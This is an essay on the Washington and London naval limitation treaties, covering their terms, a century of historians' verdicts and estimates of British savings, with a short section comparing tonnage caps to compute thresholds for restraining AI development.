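# Historians' verdicts on interwar naval limitation and their lessons for restraining AI

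## The naval treaties and the question they raise for AI

In treaties reached between 1922 and 1936, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their navies. The most important, the Washington treaty of 6 February 1922, capped each country's battleship tonnage and stopped almost all building of new battleships for ten years. Historians still disagree about the result. Some credit the treaties with saving money and calming relations between the powers, while others hold that the treaties weakened Britain and America and helped to shape the Pacific war that began in 1941. The dispute now also bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because some people who want to slow its development point to the 1920s as a time when rivals agreed to stop building their most powerful weapon.

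### The building race and the American offer

In 1919 governments judged a navy by its capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns, and three countries were competing to build them. The United States had begun a programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916, and President Woodrow Wilson refused to cut it when the First World War ended. The Japanese navy, which saw the American fleet as its most likely enemy, wanted eight battleships and eight battlecruisers to match. Britain still had the most ships, but many were becoming outdated, and its government had to choose between ordering a new generation and falling behind. The cost alarmed the British and Japanese governments. The naval historian John Maurer, in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, puts Japan's naval budget at 85 million yen in 1915 and 484 million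 in 1921, almost a third of the national budget. The British economy shrank by nearly a tenth in 1921. In America the resistance was political. Senator William Borah carried a resolution through Congress asking for talks with Britain and Japan, and President Warren Harding, who had campaigned for a big navy, sent out the invitations.

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. The audience included the entire Congress and some four hundred journalists, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020). The delegates expected a speech of welcome from Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, but he presented a list of ships to destroy. He argued that each building programme provokes the next, so the powers had to end the competition rather than regulate it, and that no country could do so alone (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation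 of Armament*, 1921). The United States therefore offered to scrap every capital ship it had under construction. It had already spent more than $330 million on these ships, and some were 60 to 80 percent complete. It asked Britain and Japan for comparable sacrifices and proposed a "naval holiday" of at least ten years, during which none of the three would build new capital ships.

| Hughes's offer | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total tons |
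|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 |

The American figures also appear in the following week's issue of The Spectator (1921). The three totals add up to 1,878,043 tons. A newspaper of 13 November (University of Oregon Libraries, 1921) gave the number of ships as 66. That count leaves out four new British ships that had only been ordered, although the tonnage total includes them. Japan was to drop eight more ships that it had planned but not started.

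Hughes also proposed limits on smaller warships. America and Britain could each have 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan could have 270,000, with separate totals for submarines. The negotiators adopted none of these figures.

The capital-ship plan survived with alterations. The Japanese insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship paid for largely by public subscriptions, and gave up an older ship in its place. The Americans then claimed the right to finish two ships, and the British the right to build two new ones. Estimates of what the powers gave up differ. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an article by a naval writer, gives 1,645,810 tons. Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) gives 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan, a total of nearly 1.78 million;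 perhaps this larger figure includes more ships that existed only on paper. The 1922 article plays down the sacrifice, noting that more than half of the tonnage consisted of ships too old, slow or weakly armed to fight in a modern battle fleet.

### What the powers signed in 1922

The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), contains these main terms:

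| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Capital ships, total tonnage | United States 525,000; British Empire 525,000; Japan 315,000; France 175,000; Italy 175,000 |
| Each capital ship | At most 35,000 tons, with guns of at most 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers, total tonnage | United States 135,000; British Empire 135,000; Japan 81,000; France 60,000; Italy 60,000 |
| Each carrier | At most 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two ships per country |
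| Cruisers and other smaller warships | At most 10,000 tons each, with guns of at most 8 inches; no limit on numbers |
| Building holiday | No new capital ships until November 1931, with listed exceptions |
| Article XIX | No new fortifications or naval bases in specified Pacific territories |
| Article XXIII | In force until the end of 1936 and beyond, unless a power gives two years' notice; notice from one power ends the treaty for all |

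The treaty measures ships in tons of standard displacement, which is the weight of a ship ready for sea, with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The signatories needed a common definition because each navy weighed ships differently. Leaving out fuel also meant that the oil ships needed to cross an ocean did not count against a country's allowance.

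The totals stand in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. They gave the United States parity, the right to a battle fleet equal to Britain's, and limited Japan's to 60 percent of that size. They were ceilings for the fleets that would exist after new ships had replaced old ones. Britain started above its ceiling, with 22 capital ships totaling 580,450 tons, and the United States started below, with 18 totaling 500,650 tons. Some summaries, such as *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), give the totals as 500,000 and 300,000 tons, the figures in Hughes's opening offer.

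The signatories set up no inspectorate. Each government promised to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, when it laid the keel, and what the ship weighed and measured on completion. Much of the rest of the treaty consisted of rules against evasion. Navies had to remove the guns, fire-control instruments and either the armour or the engines from any ship due for scrapping. They could modernise their remaining ships only to protect them against aircraft and submarines, and could add no more than 3,000 tons to each, though France and Italy had more latitude. The drafters also expected technology to change, so Article XXI required the United States to call a conference after eight years to consider whether "technical and scientific developments" required amendments.

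Article XIX, the non-fortification clause, covered most American islands in the Pacific, but not Hawaii. It also covered Japan's outlying islands, including Formosa (now Taiwan), and British possessions east of 110 degrees east, including Hong Kong but not Australia, New Zealand or Singapore. Japan had asked for the clause in return for accepting the lower ratio, because the clause made an American advance across the Pacific harder.

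Two political treaties accompanied the naval one. In the Four-Power Treaty of December 1921, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific islands, and Britain and Japan gave up their alliance, to which the Americans objected. The Nine-Power Treaty, which added Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal and China, bound the foreign powers not to seek new exclusive rights in China. Tadashi Nakatani, in 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), judges that the naval and Four-Power treaties together greatly reduced the likelihood of war in the region. On this view, the tonnage limits were only one part of the package that kept the 1920s calm, which matters to anyone who later draws on the example.

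### The later conferences, 1927 to 1936

The 1922 terms did not limit the number of auxiliaries, the warships smaller than capital ships. A navy could build as many 10,000-ton cruisers as it could afford, and the competition moved to cruisers. Britain, Japan and the United States met at Geneva in 1927 to agree on limits for auxiliaries. France and Italy stayed away, and the talks failed, chiefly because the British and Americans could not agree on cruisers.

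A conference in London did better. The treaty of 22 April 1930, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces, extended the building holiday to the end of 1936 and removed nine more capital ships from the battle fleets: five British, three American and one Japanese. It also capped the auxiliaries of the three largest navies. Ramold (2022), in *London Naval Treaty*, lists the totals:

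| 1930 limits, in tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above about 6 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty allowed Japan just under 70 percent of the American total, but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers. France and Italy signed the treaty but took no part in these caps, so the other three countries added an "escalator clause." Any of the three could exceed its limits if shipbuilding by a country outside the caps threatened it. It had to notify the other two first, and they could then raise their own limits in proportion.

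Japan ended the system by giving notice, as the 1922 treaty allowed. Its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, delivered the written notice on 29 December 1934 (Hull, 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*). Notice had to be given by 31 December for the treaty to end at the close of 1936, the earliest possible date. In an accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Tokyo wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system" and that no other power had been willing to join it in giving notice.

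The powers met again in London from December 1935. The Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. The historian Roger Dingman writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that their exit caused little alarm at the time. That March, the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. It kept a maximum size for each type of ship and required each country to announce new ships at least four months before starting them, but it set no national totals or ratio. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, rising to 16 if any signatory of the 1922 treaty refused to accept the lower limit. The earlier limits on fleet size lapsed on 31 December 1936.

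### Training compute and the comparison with AI

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A large model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

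For language models a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would then need

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,

a six followed by 24 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, would take about 17 days over it. The count excludes the computing that a finished model uses when it answers questions, which can go on for years.

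This number appeals to people who want to slow AI much as tonnage appealed to Hughes. Governments in 1921 worried about sea power, which depends on crews, bases, gunnery and geography, and which nobody could write into a table. Hughes's naval advisers told him that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of relative strength, and he built his offer on it. Tonnage thus served as a proxy, a countable quantity limited in place of the power the treaty was meant to restrain. The abilities of an AI model are at least as hard to define in a legal text, and developers cannot fully predict them before training, but they can calculate compute in advance. The largest training runs also occupy thousands of specialised chips in data centres that need a lot of electricity, so they are a little like a battleship under construction in being expensive, slow to prepare and difficult to hide.

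This is why some people propose a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies or training is forbidden. Calls for a pause resemble the building holiday, as do calls for what people in 2026 call pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable models. Tonnage and compute may not be equally good proxies. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold can become less effective. A related difficulty arose in 1921, when Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft, reasoning that builders could readily adapt them from commercial types. AI chips and models have both civilian and military uses to a far greater degree than any battleship did, and private companies own most of the leading ones.

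The comparison therefore depends on two questions. First, what did the treaties do to budgets, fleets and relations between the powers, compared with what would probably have happened without them? Second, which of the conditions that made agreement possible in 1922 and 1930 hold for AI development in 2026, and could a cap on computing power do what a cap on tonnage did?

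## How judgments of the treaties changed from 1922 to today

Opinion of the naval treaties has swung between praise and blame for a century. New evidence explains some of the swings, since historians of the 1960s and 1970s could read government papers that earlier writers had not seen. Other swings owe more to what people were worried about when they wrote. The historian Ernest May, in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), distinguished three waves of historical writing: a book of 1940, a group of histories from around 1970, and the 1994 collection itself, which contains essays on the countries that took part. Politicians, naval officers and political scientists also judged the treaties throughout, usually to defend or attack a current policy.

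### Acclaim and dissent before the war

The men who made the 1922 treaty praised it without reserve. Harding called it the start of a "new and better epoch in human affairs", and Hughes said it absolutely ended the race in naval armaments. The public largely agreed. The Senate approved the treaty after a few days of debate, with one vote against and no hearings at which naval officers could object. For the rest of the decade, according to May, commentators cited Hughes's opening offer as proof that bold risks could advance disarmament. When later conferences achieved less, these commentators blamed the negotiators for lacking his courage.

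Many officers thought the 1922 Washington treaty a mistake from the start. That year Captain Dudley Knox of the U.S. Navy published *The Eclipse of American Sea Power*. The officers generally argued that a country should fit its forces to the threats it faces, and that the treaty had instead fixed them to suit treasuries and voters. The Senate first gave them a proper hearing in 1930, when it considered the London treaty. According to Thomas Buckley's essay in Goldstein and Maurer, almost all the naval witnesses attacked both treaties. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee added that Britain had won a greater naval victory at Washington than at Trafalgar. The Senate still approved the London treaty by 58 votes to 9. The following year the U.S. Naval Institute's *London Treaty and American Naval Policy* complained that pacifist societies wanted to cut American armaments "regardless of equity."

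Opinion moved towards the officers' criticism of the treaty during the 1930s, although they had no new facts about it. After Japan occupied Manchuria and the powers started building warships again, commentators began to cite the Washington conference as a case of wishful thinking.

Harold and Margaret Sprout's *Toward a New Order of Sea Power* (1940), which May calls the first serious history of the conference, concluded that the conference had prevented an arms race but had also encouraged false expectations. The negotiators had left too much to hope, and the democracies were slow to give up hoping, so they ended up at a disadvantage. May sums this up as a double moral, of which later readers often kept only half. It is right to take risks for peace, but negotiators should also settle the details, check that everyone complies, and rely as little as possible on goodwill.

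### Opposite lessons from the Pacific war

During the Second World War, American politicians looked for reasons the country had been weak at the start. In *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, David Walsh (1944), who chaired the Senate's naval committee, wrote that after the 1922 treaty the country was "lulled into sleep" by the idea that America should disarm first and set an example. He hoped his account would help determine the size of the postwar navy. His evidence counts against Congress more than against the treaty. He complained that the United States had neglected cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the 1922 treaty left every country free to build. In 1930 he had tried and failed to commit the Senate to building up to the new limits.

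Rear Admiral Samuel Eliot Morison went further in his popular histories of the naval war. According to Roger Dingman's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Morison called disarmament a delusion that left Guam and the Philippines defenceless, and thought the navy would have been readier for war if the United States had never signed a naval treaty.

This view may have come from Commodore Dudley W. Knox, who had attacked the treaty in 1922. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Chronological Bibliography of Writings of Commodore Dudley W. Knox, USN* lists his essay on the interwar navy in the first volume of Morison's large history, published in 1947. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2026) suspects that Morison based his later chapter on that essay. It also notes that many of the people involved were still alive and still arguing, and that Morison wrongly denied that the 1930 treaty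 limited smaller ships. If Morison did rely on the essay, his widely read history of the 1960s repeated the officers' 1922 complaint with little new research.

Writers in postwar Japan came to the opposite conclusion. According to Dingman, *Road to the Pacific War*, a seven-volume history published in Tokyo in 1962 and 1963, implies that Japan prospered and grew stronger relative to other countries while the treaties lasted. On this view, Japan might have continued to do so, and perhaps have avoided the war, if its weak political leaders had stood up to aggressive admirals and generals.

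The American and Japanese verdicts can both be right, because the historians asked different questions. Morison asked whether the United States would have fought better without the treaties, while the Japanese historians asked whether Japan would have fought at all if it had kept them. The treaties may have left America less ready for a war that Japan might have avoided by keeping to them.

### The archival histories and the nuclear arms debate

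The second wave began with Sadao Asada's 1962 doctoral thesis on relations between Japan and the United States. It circulated on microfilm, and May believes it had more readers than many books. Stephen Roskill wrote on the British navy (1968), William Braisted on the American navy (1971), and Buckley (1970) and Dingman (1976) on the Washington conference. Stephen Pelz (1974) studied the last conference and saw its failure as the start of the naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor.

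May observes that the studies by Asada, Roskill, Braisted, Buckley and Dingman all stress how far domestic politics shaped each government's policy. Private papers suggest that the American offer of 1921 was more calculated than the older story, in which Hughes took a brave gamble for peace. Harding said before the conference that he would talk sweetly to the other powers at first, and race them if they refused. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, dined with him a month before the opening and recorded that Harding still felt strongly about finishing the six American battlecruisers. Lodge did not "for a moment believe" that Britain or Japan would accept the offer, but he expected a refusal to put the blame on them. Congress would then have been more willing to pay for the ships. Dingman concluded that the offer took the form it did mainly for domestic reasons, and the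 U.S. Navy's official history pages now also present the conference as Harding's chance to build political capital. The offer was real, since Harding kept to it when the others accepted, but it is a poor example of trust between rivals.

Ernest Andrade, working from the same archives, judged the results more kindly. In his 1966 doctoral thesis, *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, he concluded that the treaties had been "generally successful" in promoting American security. He found that naval planners adapted to the treaty limits far more easily than to neglect by Congress. He also noticed that disarmament conferences tended to succeed when the countries had few deep quarrels, which suggests that part of a treaty's apparent effect may come from the calm that made it possible.

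Meanwhile, people had begun citing the treaties in arguments about nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and sceptics pointed to the naval treaties as evidence that any such scheme needed strict enforcement, the cautious half of the lesson the Sprouts had drawn. Scholars used the case again when the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on missiles in 1969. Hedley Bull, an Oxford political scientist, warned that limits on one weapon encourage work on others. Other political scientists drew on Buckley and Dingman to argue that a government should not sign an arms agreement without lasting public support, and should not count on public opinion to restrain the Soviet side.

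John Maurer, in his essay for Goldstein and Maurer, writes that the arms control debates of the 1970s and 1980s drove much of the scholarship. In 1972 the British historian Corelli Barnett called the Washington conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history," because Britain gave up its Japanese alliance and the chance to build a stronger fleet. Bruce Berkowitz, an American critic of arms control, suggested in 1987 that the treaty may have been irrelevant, since none of the parliaments would have paid for a naval race anyway. These criticisms conflict, because if Britain would not have built the ships in any case, the treaty cannot have deprived it of a stronger fleet.

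Maurer replies that Berkowitz read the experience of the nuclear talks back into the 1920s. Britain had already tried and failed twice in 1919 to reach a naval agreement with the Americans. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, thought the Washington conference so unlikely to succeed that he stayed at home, and most of those involved expected at best an agreement that let the Americans finish their ships. This is good evidence that nobody at the time thought the outcome inevitable. It is weaker evidence that the race would have run its full course, because parliaments can still refuse the money after a conference fails.

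### Verdicts since 1990

May wrote his foreword after the Cold War, when governments were again trying to build a new international order. He therefore saw the Washington conference less as an arms agreement than as one of several linked settlements of the 1920s, along with the Lausanne treaties of 1923 on the former Ottoman Empire and the Locarno treaties of 1925 on western Europe. He argued that all of them depended on the American economy and fell apart when it collapsed. If he was right, the tonnage limits were only one part of that order and deserve less of the blame for what followed. May more or less admits that his reading, too, reflects the concerns of its time.

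Sixteen years later, in 2010, Dingman's article for the U.S. Naval Institute listed three points on which historians now generally agree:

1. The treaties promoted international harmony and reduced spending on defence, as their makers had hoped.
2. They did not end competition among naval professionals, who went on competing in the design of ships, the upkeep of fleets and ideas about how to win battles.
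3. Their survival and their usefulness depended on international conditions, which were favourable in the 1920s and hostile in the 1930s.

He also reported newer studies that reverse part of Morison's verdict. According to these studies, tight treaty limits and budgets together pushed American admirals to rethink their ships and plans, which prepared them better for the Pacific war.

The first point is the least secure. On spending, Buckley wrote in the 1994 collection that American naval appropriations stayed at around $350 million a year through the 1920s, and that no historian had yet worked out how much the treaty saved. On harmony, the main dissent is *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (2022) by Matthew Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. Costlow argues that agreements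 of this kind reflect good relations and do not create them. He notes that Japan accepted the ratio to constrain two stronger rivals, and that its defence planners came to regard war with the United States as inevitable just as the treaty took effect. He suggests that New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, may be similarly constraining the United States.

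Costlow's evidence about Japanese planners is hard to reconcile with the view that the treaties simply eased tension. But that evidence concerns the navy, and the government in Tokyo overruled the navy's hardliners in both 1922 and 1930. Costlow also relies heavily on Maurer, who wrote that Britain and America made "a serious strategic blunder" by trying to preserve the naval limits in the 1930s when they should have rearmed. However, Maurer credits the 1922 agreement with preventing a cold war between Britain and the United States, so his verdict on the first decade is close to Dingman's.

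Nobody seriously disputes the other two points. Costlow himself stresses that naval competition shifted to cruisers and that an arms treaty's potential depends on politics.

John Jordan's *Warships After Washington*, published in the United States in 2012, follows the five fleets from 1922 to 1930. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Jordan differs from many earlier writers in that he doesn't regard the treaty as a disaster for any country that signed it. Michael Ellis draws a stronger conclusion from the book in *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), an opinion article for the Libertarian Institute. He argues that the treaty stopped the race in capital ships, as the powers had intended. Every navy bent the rules, he writes, especially the 10,000-ton limit for a cruiser, but none built more capital ships than its allowance.

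Ellis defends the treaty, and believes that historians who mention it usually call it a complete failure. The blog Naval Gazing supposes instead that all serious historians today would accept that the treaties were probably good for everyone involved. Dingman's list suggests that Naval Gazing is closer to the truth about specialists, though the blog overstates how much they agree. The older condemnation survives mostly in writing about defence policy.

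### Judging a treaty by the war that followed

Ellis complains that people call the treaty a failure because the Second World War happened. The introduction to Goldstein and Maurer's edited volume supports his complaint. The editors grant that in 1922 the negotiators appeared to have achieved their most ambitious aims, but remark that from the perspective of the war the conference looks like "a futile exercise." Yet the limits on fleet size lapsed five years before Pearl Harbor, and governments made many decisions in those years that no treaty forced on them.

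One way to avoid hindsight is to judge the treaty by its own aims, as Ellis does. This is fair to the negotiators but leaves out effects they did not intend, such as any delay in rearming. Another way is to set aside the question of success or failure. Following the historian Joseph Maiolo, Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* does this and examines the methods and assumptions that diplomats brought to Washington. This approach may explain how rivals came to agree, but it does not show whether the agreement was wise.

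Judging whether the treaties did good or harm therefore requires estimating what would have happened without them. Maurer warns that such counterfactuals can turn into idle speculation, but the critics and defenders all depend on one, whether or not they spell it out. Barnett's argument holds only if Britain could have afforded twelve new capital ships and kept its alliance with Japan without driving the Americans to build more. Morison's holds only if Congress would have paid for a larger fleet and for fortified bases in the western Pacific. Andrade thought it certain that Congress would have refused the bases, and for years Congress would not pay even for the ships that the treaties allowed.

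## Budget records: did the treaties save money?

The naval treaties probably saved money, but much less than the fall in naval budgets after 1922 suggests, because governments were already cutting spending when they signed. The treaties mostly prevented a future rise in spending, which budget records can't show. Any estimate of the saving therefore depends on how many battleships legislatures would otherwise have paid for.

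### What the navies cost

The British figures are the most complete. *The Royal Navy, 1922-1930*, a master's thesis at McGill University (DesRosiers, 1966), lists British naval and total government spending for each year from 1913 to 1936. The table below shows these figures alongside some Japanese ones. Each year starts in April, and the percentages are the navy's share of national spending. The Japanese amounts from 1930 onwards are budgets rather than final accounts, and the Japanese amount for 1924 is estimated from the navy's share. A dash marks a year with no comparable figure.

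| Year | Britain, £ million | Share | Japan, million yen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 154.1 | 9% | – | – |
| 1920 | 92.5 | 8% | – | – |
| 1921 | 76.0 | 7% | 484 | 32% |
| 1922 | 58.5 | 7% | – | – |
| 1923 | 54.1 | 7% | – | – |
| 1924 | 55.7 | 7% | about 240 | 15% |
| 1925 | 60.0 | 7% | – | – |
| 1926 | 57.1 | 7% | – | – |
| 1927 | 57.1 | 7% | – | – |
| 1928 | 58.1 | 7% | – | – |
| 1929 | 56.0 | 7% | – | – |
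| 1930 | 52.3 | 6% | 263 | 16% |
| 1931 | 51.0 | 6% | 211 | 14% |
| 1932 | 50.2 | 6% | – | – |
| 1933 | 53.4 | 7% | 404 | 17% |
| 1934 | 56.6 | 7% | 488 | 23% |
| 1935 | 64.9 | 8% | – | – |
| 1936 | 81.0 | 9% | – | 26% |

A second table in the thesis gives British totals for 1926 to 1928 that differ by up to £1 million, too little to matter here. About two points of the Japanese rise in 1934 come from an accounting change, because the government moved the postal service out of its main budget that year.

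The percentages for 1924 match those that William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister responsible for the navy), gave Parliament in April 1925. According to Hansard (1925), another member immediately asked whether the comparison was misleading, since Britain was paying so much interest on its national debt. The objection was fair, because the navy took a quarter of British spending in 1913, when total spending was only a quarter of what it was in 1924. In pounds, the navy cost more in 1924 than before the war.

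American spending was flatter, at about $350 million a year in the 1920s, according to Buckley. Wallis's *Federal government expenditure, by major function* gives yearly figures for 1900 to 1939 but combines all "major national security" spending in one column, so it does not show naval spending separately.

### Why the fall after 1922 proves little

British naval spending fell by £100 million between 1919 and 1923. About £78 million of that fall came before April 1922, when the first financial year after the signing of the Washington treaty began. Britain was sending wartime sailors home and laying up ships. The Admiralty had cut the capital ships in full commission to twenty in 1920 and to sixteen in 1921, before the Washington conference met.

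No treaty limited the British army, yet its spending fell faster than the navy's. By DesRosiers's figures, army spending fell 49 percent between 1921 and 1924, from £86 million to £44 million, while naval spending fell 27 percent. The comparison is rough because the army had its own reasons for shrinking, but these figures alone give no sign that treaty limits reduced naval spending.

In 1919 the British government introduced the Ten Year Rule, telling both services to plan on the assumption that "no great war was to be anticipated within the next ten years." The Treasury could cite the rule whenever it opposed new weapons. On 10 February 1922, four days after the treaty was signed in Washington, a committee under Sir Eric Geddes called for £21 million of cuts to the navy on top of whatever the treaty saved. The Admiralty fought the proposal hard in the Cabinet. The budget for 1922 was £17.5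 million lower than the year before, but that reduction cannot be cleanly divided between the treaty, the committee and the end of wartime costs.

Prices were falling too. After the postwar boom collapsed in the winter of 1920-21, a pound bought more coal, steel and food, so part of the drop in spending came from lower prices rather than cuts to ships or men.

Other governments were also under pressure to economise. Costlow points out that the American Congress wanted to balance the budget and satisfy a strong peace movement. He also quotes Kato Tomosaburo, the Japanese navy minister, who had designed the plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. When Kato heard of the American invitation, he said that there was "no chance" of building that fleet and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he could.

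Japan's figures, however, are harder to explain by general cuts in government spending. Its naval spending roughly halved between 1921 and 1924, while total government spending rose from 1,490 million yen to 1,625 million. The navy's share of spending therefore fell, whereas in Britain it stayed near 7 percent throughout the 1920s. This fits the view that the treaty affected the Japanese budget more than the British one, although Kato's remark suggests that some of the cut would have happened without it.

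### A calculation for Britain

The saving from a naval treaty is:

saving = building avoided + upkeep avoided − extra spending on ships outside the cap − cost of cancellation

Britain has the best figures for working out whether the treaties saved money during the building holiday, roughly the ten financial years from April 1922 to March 1932.

**Building avoided.** Before the conference, the British government was resigned to building at least eight new capital ships and perhaps twelve, according to Maurer's essay in Goldstein and Maurer. Admiral Sir John Jellicoe had recommended twelve in 1919 as the minimum for keeping up with the United States. A reasonable assumption for the price per ship is £7.5 million, about what Britain paid for each of the two battleships the treaty let it build, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*. At that price, twelve ships would have cost £90 million. The true cost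 may have been higher, because the ships the Admiralty had in mind were larger.

The treaty saved Britain less upkeep than the list of scrapped ships suggests. Britain gave up twenty existing capital ships, but DesRosiers found that the Admiralty had already marked sixteen of them for disposal, so the treaty removed only four that the navy might have kept. Jellicoe estimated that a Pacific fleet with sixteen capital ships would cost £14 million a year to run, or a little under £0.9 million for each capital ship and its share of the supporting vessels. On that basis, four ships would have cost at most £3.5 million a year, or £35 million over the decade. If the Admiralty would soon have retired them too, the saving was close to nothing.

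The treaty led to extra spending on other ships, including cruisers, because navies quickly treated its 10,000-ton maximum for a cruiser as the normal size. Most cruisers Britain built during the First World War were between 3,750 and 5,500 tons. Between 1927 and 1930 the Royal Navy completed eleven of 10,000 tons, and Australia received two more. Payments to private shipyards rose from 5.6 percent of British naval spending in 1922 to 15.2 percent in 1927, or from about £3.3 million to £8.8 million.

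Construction spending, including work in the navy's own dockyards, exceeded the 1922 level by a total of £38 million over the next nine years. About £15 million of that went to the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*. It is unclear how much of the other £23 million was due to the treaty, because Britain would have had to replace worn-out cruisers anyway, though perhaps with smaller ones. The amount to deduct from the treaty's savings for ships built in place of the cancelled ones is therefore between £15 million and £38 million.

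The cost of cancelling ships includes only new spending, such as compensation to shipbuilders. Money already spent on unfinished ships could not be recovered whether or not a navy completed them, so it doesn't reduce the later saving. Britain's four new ships were still being designed, so cancelling them was presumably cheap. Japan had to pay gratuities to the officers and men it discharged because of the treaty, and Bridgeman told Parliament that Japan had borrowed the money.

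The result depends heavily on what Parliament would have done without a treaty. In the first case below, Britain builds all twelve ships. In the second, Parliament pays only for the four the government announced in 1921.

| Britain, April 1922 to March 1932, £ million | Twelve ships built | Parliament stops at four |
|---|---|---|
| Building avoided | 90 | 30 |
| Upkeep avoided | 0 to 35 | 0 |
| Ships built instead | −15 to −38 | −15 to −38 |
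| Cancellation | small | small |
| **Saving** | **52 to 110** | **−8 to 15** |

Britain spent about £560 million on its navy in those ten years. The saving in the first case is 9 to 20 percent of that. In the second case it is close to zero, and if Parliament had also refused the four ships, the treaty would have saved nothing.

Leopold Amery, who became First Lord after the treaty, gave a much higher figure in 1923, putting the British saving at £15 million to £20 million a year. His estimate is believable for the years of heaviest building, since twelve ships built over six years would have cost £15 million a year. It is too high as an average for the decade unless a second round of ships had followed the first. A second round was possible, since in February 1921 Winston Churchill wanted about four capital ships a year for four or five years, which at the same price would have cost between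 £120 million and £150 million. But Amery was also defending the navy against further cuts, so he had reason to stress how much it had already given up.

### Would anyone have paid for the ships?

The two columns roughly match the two sides of an argument between Bruce Berkowitz and John Maurer. Berkowitz thought the treaty may have been irrelevant because no parliament would have paid for a naval race. He also compared arms treaties to price controls, which hold down a price without removing the cause of inflation. On this view, once the powers had capped battleships, they spent the money on other weapons.

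Maurer, in Goldstein and Maurer, answers this question using British government papers. His best point is that Britain had already tried restraint without a treaty. At the end of the war it cancelled three unfinished *Hood*-class battlecruisers, hoping that the Americans would slow their programme in return. They did not, and after the failed talks of 1919 the government reluctantly decided, over the winter of 1920-21, to build. Churchill's change of mind shows how far opinion had moved, since in August 1919 he had argued that Britain could stop building all major warships.

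On the price-control argument, Maurer accepts that the treaty encouraged countries to build large cruisers, but thinks this competition was much cheaper and less provocative than a battleship race would have been. The British figures support him on cost, since even the whole £38 million rise in construction spending would have bought only about five capital ships.

Maurer's evidence concerns ministers' intentions, which Parliament could still have refused to fund. When the government announced the four new ships in 1921, it denied contemplating any building programme "in answer to those of any other Power," in a statement quoted by DesRosiers. Many members of Parliament were unwilling to pay even for a navy equal to the strongest foreign one, and the former prime minister H. H. Asquith attacked that standard as an invitation to compete.

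In *Decline of the Dreadnought*, a doctoral thesis based on Cabinet and Admiralty records, Gamble (1993) accepts that most historians explain Britain's decision by its weak finances, but argues that Cabinet ministers had also stopped believing that battleships decided wars at sea. Disputes in 1920 over submarines and the battle of Jutland led them to set up an inquiry, independent of the Admiralty, into the battleship's future. If Gamble is right, these ministers would probably not have kept paying for twelve new ships.

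The British programme was also a response to the American one, so if Congress had stopped the money, Britain would have lost much of its case for building. Congress had reasons to economise, but many of the American ships were well advanced. Maurer estimates that after another year's work seven more of them would have been over half complete, and politicians find it hard to scrap a ship in that state. Without a treaty, perhaps the most likely outcome is that Congress would have finished some of the ships and abandoned the rest, and that Britain would have built more than four but fewer than twelve.

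With eight ships and no allowance for upkeep, the estimated British saving is £22 million to £45 million over ten years, or 4 to 8 percent of naval spending. This range indicates only the scale of the saving, because each ship added or removed changes it by £7.5 million and the deduction for cruisers is largely a matter of judgment. It is reasonably safe to conclude that the treaty saved Britain some money, but the evidence does not support a single figure. The evidence for the United States and Japan is too thin even for a range.

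### The 1930 treaty

The London treaty of 1930 extended the building holiday, which let Britain put off spending about £7.5 million per ship during the Depression. The treaty also capped cruisers, where new spending had mainly gone. However, postponing a ship saved less than cancelling it, because the old ships kept ageing and a navy that wanted to keep its battle fleet would have to pay for replacements later.

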